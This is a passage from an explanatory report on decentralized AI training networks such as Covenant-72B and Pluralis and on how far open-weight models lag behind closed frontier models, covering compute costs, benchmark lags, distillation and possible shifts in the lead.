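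A network of volunteers as powerful as Folding@home would therefore be far behind Astra, while one with Bitcoin's resources could match it. Unlike Folding@home, Bitcoin pays its contributors. Epoch AI thinks existing training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. It still expects them to stay close enough to the frontier to produce useful open models.

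Paying contributors could conflict with openness, because a network can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download. Avraham and colleagues propose splitting the model so that no participant ever holds all its weights, which would let the contributors keep its commercial value. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops this idea for both training and using a model. Such a model wouldn't be open-weight, though it might have thousands of owners. Bittensor pays contributors in tokens instead, which lets a project give its model away for as long as people want to buy the tokens.

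### How far would the money go?

The Sentient Foundation's $42 million programme for open AGI is large for this field. Epoch AI assumes that a rack of 72 chips costs about $3 million, so the money would buy 14 racks, or about 1,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic's share offering in November was worth about $81 billion, nearly 2,000 times as much.

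Internet training projects can avoid buying chips by using ones that other people already own. This saves money if the chips would otherwise sit idle, although their owners still have to pay for electricity. But owners of the best chips can rent them to somebody else. Covenant AI's participants needed data-centre hardware, so the project had to compete with other customers for it. Pluralis's consumer cards have fewer alternative uses in AI, but it would take an enormous number of them to match a frontier cluster.

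### The same methods help large companies

A frontier lab can also train one model across many sites, and it can afford much better connections. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would share 4,800 km of dedicated fibre carrying 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the capacity of the home connection in the DeepSeek example. At that speed, the sites could exchange updates after every batch without DiLoCo. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, this would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

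The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the data centres, excluding about $150 billion for the racks. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for one, because it's simpler to run. But Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join AI clusters in different regions.

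Google is also still improving DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version meant to make distributed training more resilient. Better methods make larger training runs over the internet possible, but they may not narrow the gap between the decentralized networks and the labs, because the labs can use them too. To narrow it, the networks would have to add computers faster than the labs do.

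### Who controls the network?

Covenant-72B's design gave some participants much more power than others, regardless of who was right in Covenant AI's dispute with Jacob Steeves over control of Bittensor.

A participant called a validator scored everyone's updates and chose which ones to use. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and 17 had theirs accepted. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that the validator with the most tokens at stake, or the most trusted one, also kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed to join. When validators ran out of memory, other participants could fall out of sync. Participants exchanged all their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

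Pluralis has a more explicit gatekeeper. Avraham and colleagues call their run "permissionless", but a single service, the Authorizer, controls which machines may join and assigns each one a part of the model to train. It also issues credentials that expire, so Pluralis can remove a machine by declining to renew them. A run open to strangers needs some defence against faulty or malicious updates, but whoever operates these controls can also exclude people for other reasons.

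Covenant-72B had run on a part of Bittensor called Subnet 3. On 2 June, less than two months after Covenant's exit, the Teutonic contest began there. The technical report that dendriteholdings asks users to cite lists Steeves as its first author. This shows that Steeves remained closely involved in the subnet, though it doesn't prove Covenant's allegations.

Covenant AI had released the weights, so nobody could take the finished model away from it or anyone else. But to train a successor outside Bittensor, Covenant AI would need new participants and another way to pay them.

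## Does the small gap between open and closed models show that open projects can win?

Open-weight models have stayed close to the best closed ones on much smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese open-weight developers, combined. Yet Mozilla writes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models have "caught up on capability and price". Open-source advocates conclude from results like these that money doesn't decide who reaches AGI first.

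Some individual comparisons support them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Among closed models from the previous summer, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with roughly 11 times as much compute, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 with nearly 90 times as much. The compute figures for the two closed models are speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Kimi K2.5 achieved a similar score with much less compute.

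### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model and finding the first closed model that was at least as good. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release. Kimi was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

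Other major releases since 2024 lagged by two to six months. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, with no obvious trend.

These figures measure how long ago models first reached a given level of ability. They don't predict when an open model will match the current leader, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend in another Artificial Analysis index and forecast that the lag would be zero on 3 December. The average lag across 18 benchmarks did not support this forecast, as it had stayed at just under five months.

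Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months, but it covered almost three years, so the two results don't show that the lag is growing.

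Researchers have also tested models on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own hacking tests.

| Test | Date of result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average from January 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, average from January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
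| AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because of statistical choices. Epoch AI's figure rises from four months to six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

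The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models trailed closed models by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which may raise its score more than its general ability. But hosting problems may explain part of the difference. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse.

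Open models also seem to be further behind on long tasks. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, matched a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks. On longer exercises, it only matched one from the previous November.

Benchmarks may also miss some of what makes a model useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of tests. They still prefer Fable for daily work at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

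Their main finding is that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it was 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

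But the leaders also release models faster now. By the same analysis, a new one came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. At those rates, the open models were about two releases behind when they caught up with o1-preview and nearly three behind when they caught up with Opus 4.5, so catching up sooner has not brought them closer to the newest models.

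For the same reason, a lag of a few months leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months on METR's time horizons, with the horizons of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, the same lag makes that ratio 2.3.

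All these estimates also measure the gap from when a closed model becomes public, and labs often have better models in private. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They suggest that Anthropic may have finished Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for just as long, Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost six months behind when Moonshot released its weights. Moonshot presumably also held its model for a while, which would reduce the gap.

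So the three-month figure is probably accurate for public models on familiar tests. For unfamiliar or long tasks, six to ten months seems more realistic, and the lag behind the labs' private models may be even longer.

### How followers keep up

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute over time, which helps developers who come later. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher on the ECI than the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and used about a sixth of the training compute.

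Followers also learn from the leaders' methods. Some methods are public, and researchers can often work out others once they know that a result is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

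However, the leaders benefit from most of this too. They can read open research and hire people away from their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Even a follower that understood a new closed model perfectly on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation takes little data compared with pretraining. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

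Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can make up for a severalfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

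Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he emphasizes environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Frontier labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. This works well for programming, where plenty of material is public. He expects open models to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private.

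Most of these methods can help a follower get close to the leader but not overtake it. A follower can distil a model only after someone has built it, and can buy an environment second-hand only after someone else has bought it new. According to Epoch AI, a company with less compute can only overtake by finding better algorithms and data faster than the leaders do. That happens occasionally, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. But testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, so Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

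In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert says open models could win outright if a scientific breakthrough stayed hidden from the leading labs, or if AI progress hit a wall. He thinks both are possible but very unlikely. A project like Marin couldn't keep a breakthrough hidden, because it publishes its experiments as it runs them. A wall would let open projects catch up with the leading labs, but it would probably keep them from going further too.

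### Who makes the best open-weight models?

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases for 2026 up to August: Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's chart, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

All of these developers are companies that train on data-centre hardware and decide for themselves what to release. Most don't explain how to rebuild their models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

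The budgets of open-model companies such as Moonshot are small only compared with those of the frontier labs. Lambert writes that competing seriously costs billions of dollars. Moonshot used about 12 times as much compute to train Kimi K2.5 as Covenant AI and its participants used to train Covenant-72B in the largest joint training run over the internet.

The success of Kimi and GLM therefore shows that a company with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay within months of them while releasing its weights. But we can infer very little from it about whether a network with less than a thousandth of the leaders' compute could do the same.

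Marin is a better test of open development, though it also relies on a central supply of chips. Its 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The team used 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. Hall (2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*) says it had only ten full-time members, and described the run in September as going "almost boringly well".

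That's impressive for such a small group, but the team never expected to take the lead. Dial says it aimed to approach the frontier and stuck closely to designs it had already tested because a failed run would have been so costly. The run used less than half as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which was already more than nine months old. No comparison between the finished model and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared, and one wouldn't be fair until Marin has completed post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

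Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Marin's smaller Snowball model, which has been through post-training, is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is partly because of Marin's openness. Very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and other new labs buy private datasets, which Marin has chosen not to do. On the other hand, Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially. Such help is one of the main advantages an open project could have, but Marin has only just begun to benefit from it.

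### What could change the order?

A slowdown that affected only the frontier labs would help everyone else. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging those labs to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed it and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously. The White House objected, and Beijing denounced it as fearmongering.

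Goertzel thinks much of the worry is reasonable and sincere, but that self-interest and elitism are mixed in with it. He also rejects getting AGI into the right hands as the answer, because he thinks everyone has the tendencies that lead to harm.

If the frontier labs stopped improving their models and the Chinese companies kept up their pace, open-weight models would match the best public models in about three months and the labs' private models some time later. After that, the Chinese companies would probably find progress harder, because they would have no better models to copy.

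Decentralized networks would gain much less. Even if the frontier labs never trained anything larger than GPT-6 Astra, and training over the internet returned to its earlier growth of 20-fold a year, the networks would need more than two and a half years to catch up.

Progress also shows little sign of slowing. Between the start of September and 3 December, the best public score on the Progress Index rose from about 337 to 368, and Amodei's company set the new record.

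AI-driven research could have the opposite effect. Everyone can use AI to speed up research, but the frontier labs get the best models first and have more chips to run them on. METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before. Suppose a leader doubles its speed in this way while a follower three months behind keeps its old pace. A year later, the follower would be seven and a half months behind, and the difference in ability would be five times as large.

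Public measurements don't yet show the closed models' lead growing. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised by this, given how much more compute the closed models' developers have. He still expects the lead to grow, partly because frontier labs can learn from the work people do with their agents. He also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding problems as early as late 2026, and that these will affect their models three to nine months later. If he's right, the effects should be visible in 2027, but he also thinks benchmarks miss some of the closed models' advantages, which makes his prediction harder to test.

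Finally, the companies that make the best open-weight models could stop releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open AI was "the path forward", but in April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. But Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek-R1's success, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

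Lambert expects companies to become less open overall, because few of them have a financial reason to give models away. Nvidia is an exception, since people who build on open models buy its chips. If Moonshot had decided to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight model on 3 December could have been as much as 177 days behind instead of 93, even with no change in the technology.
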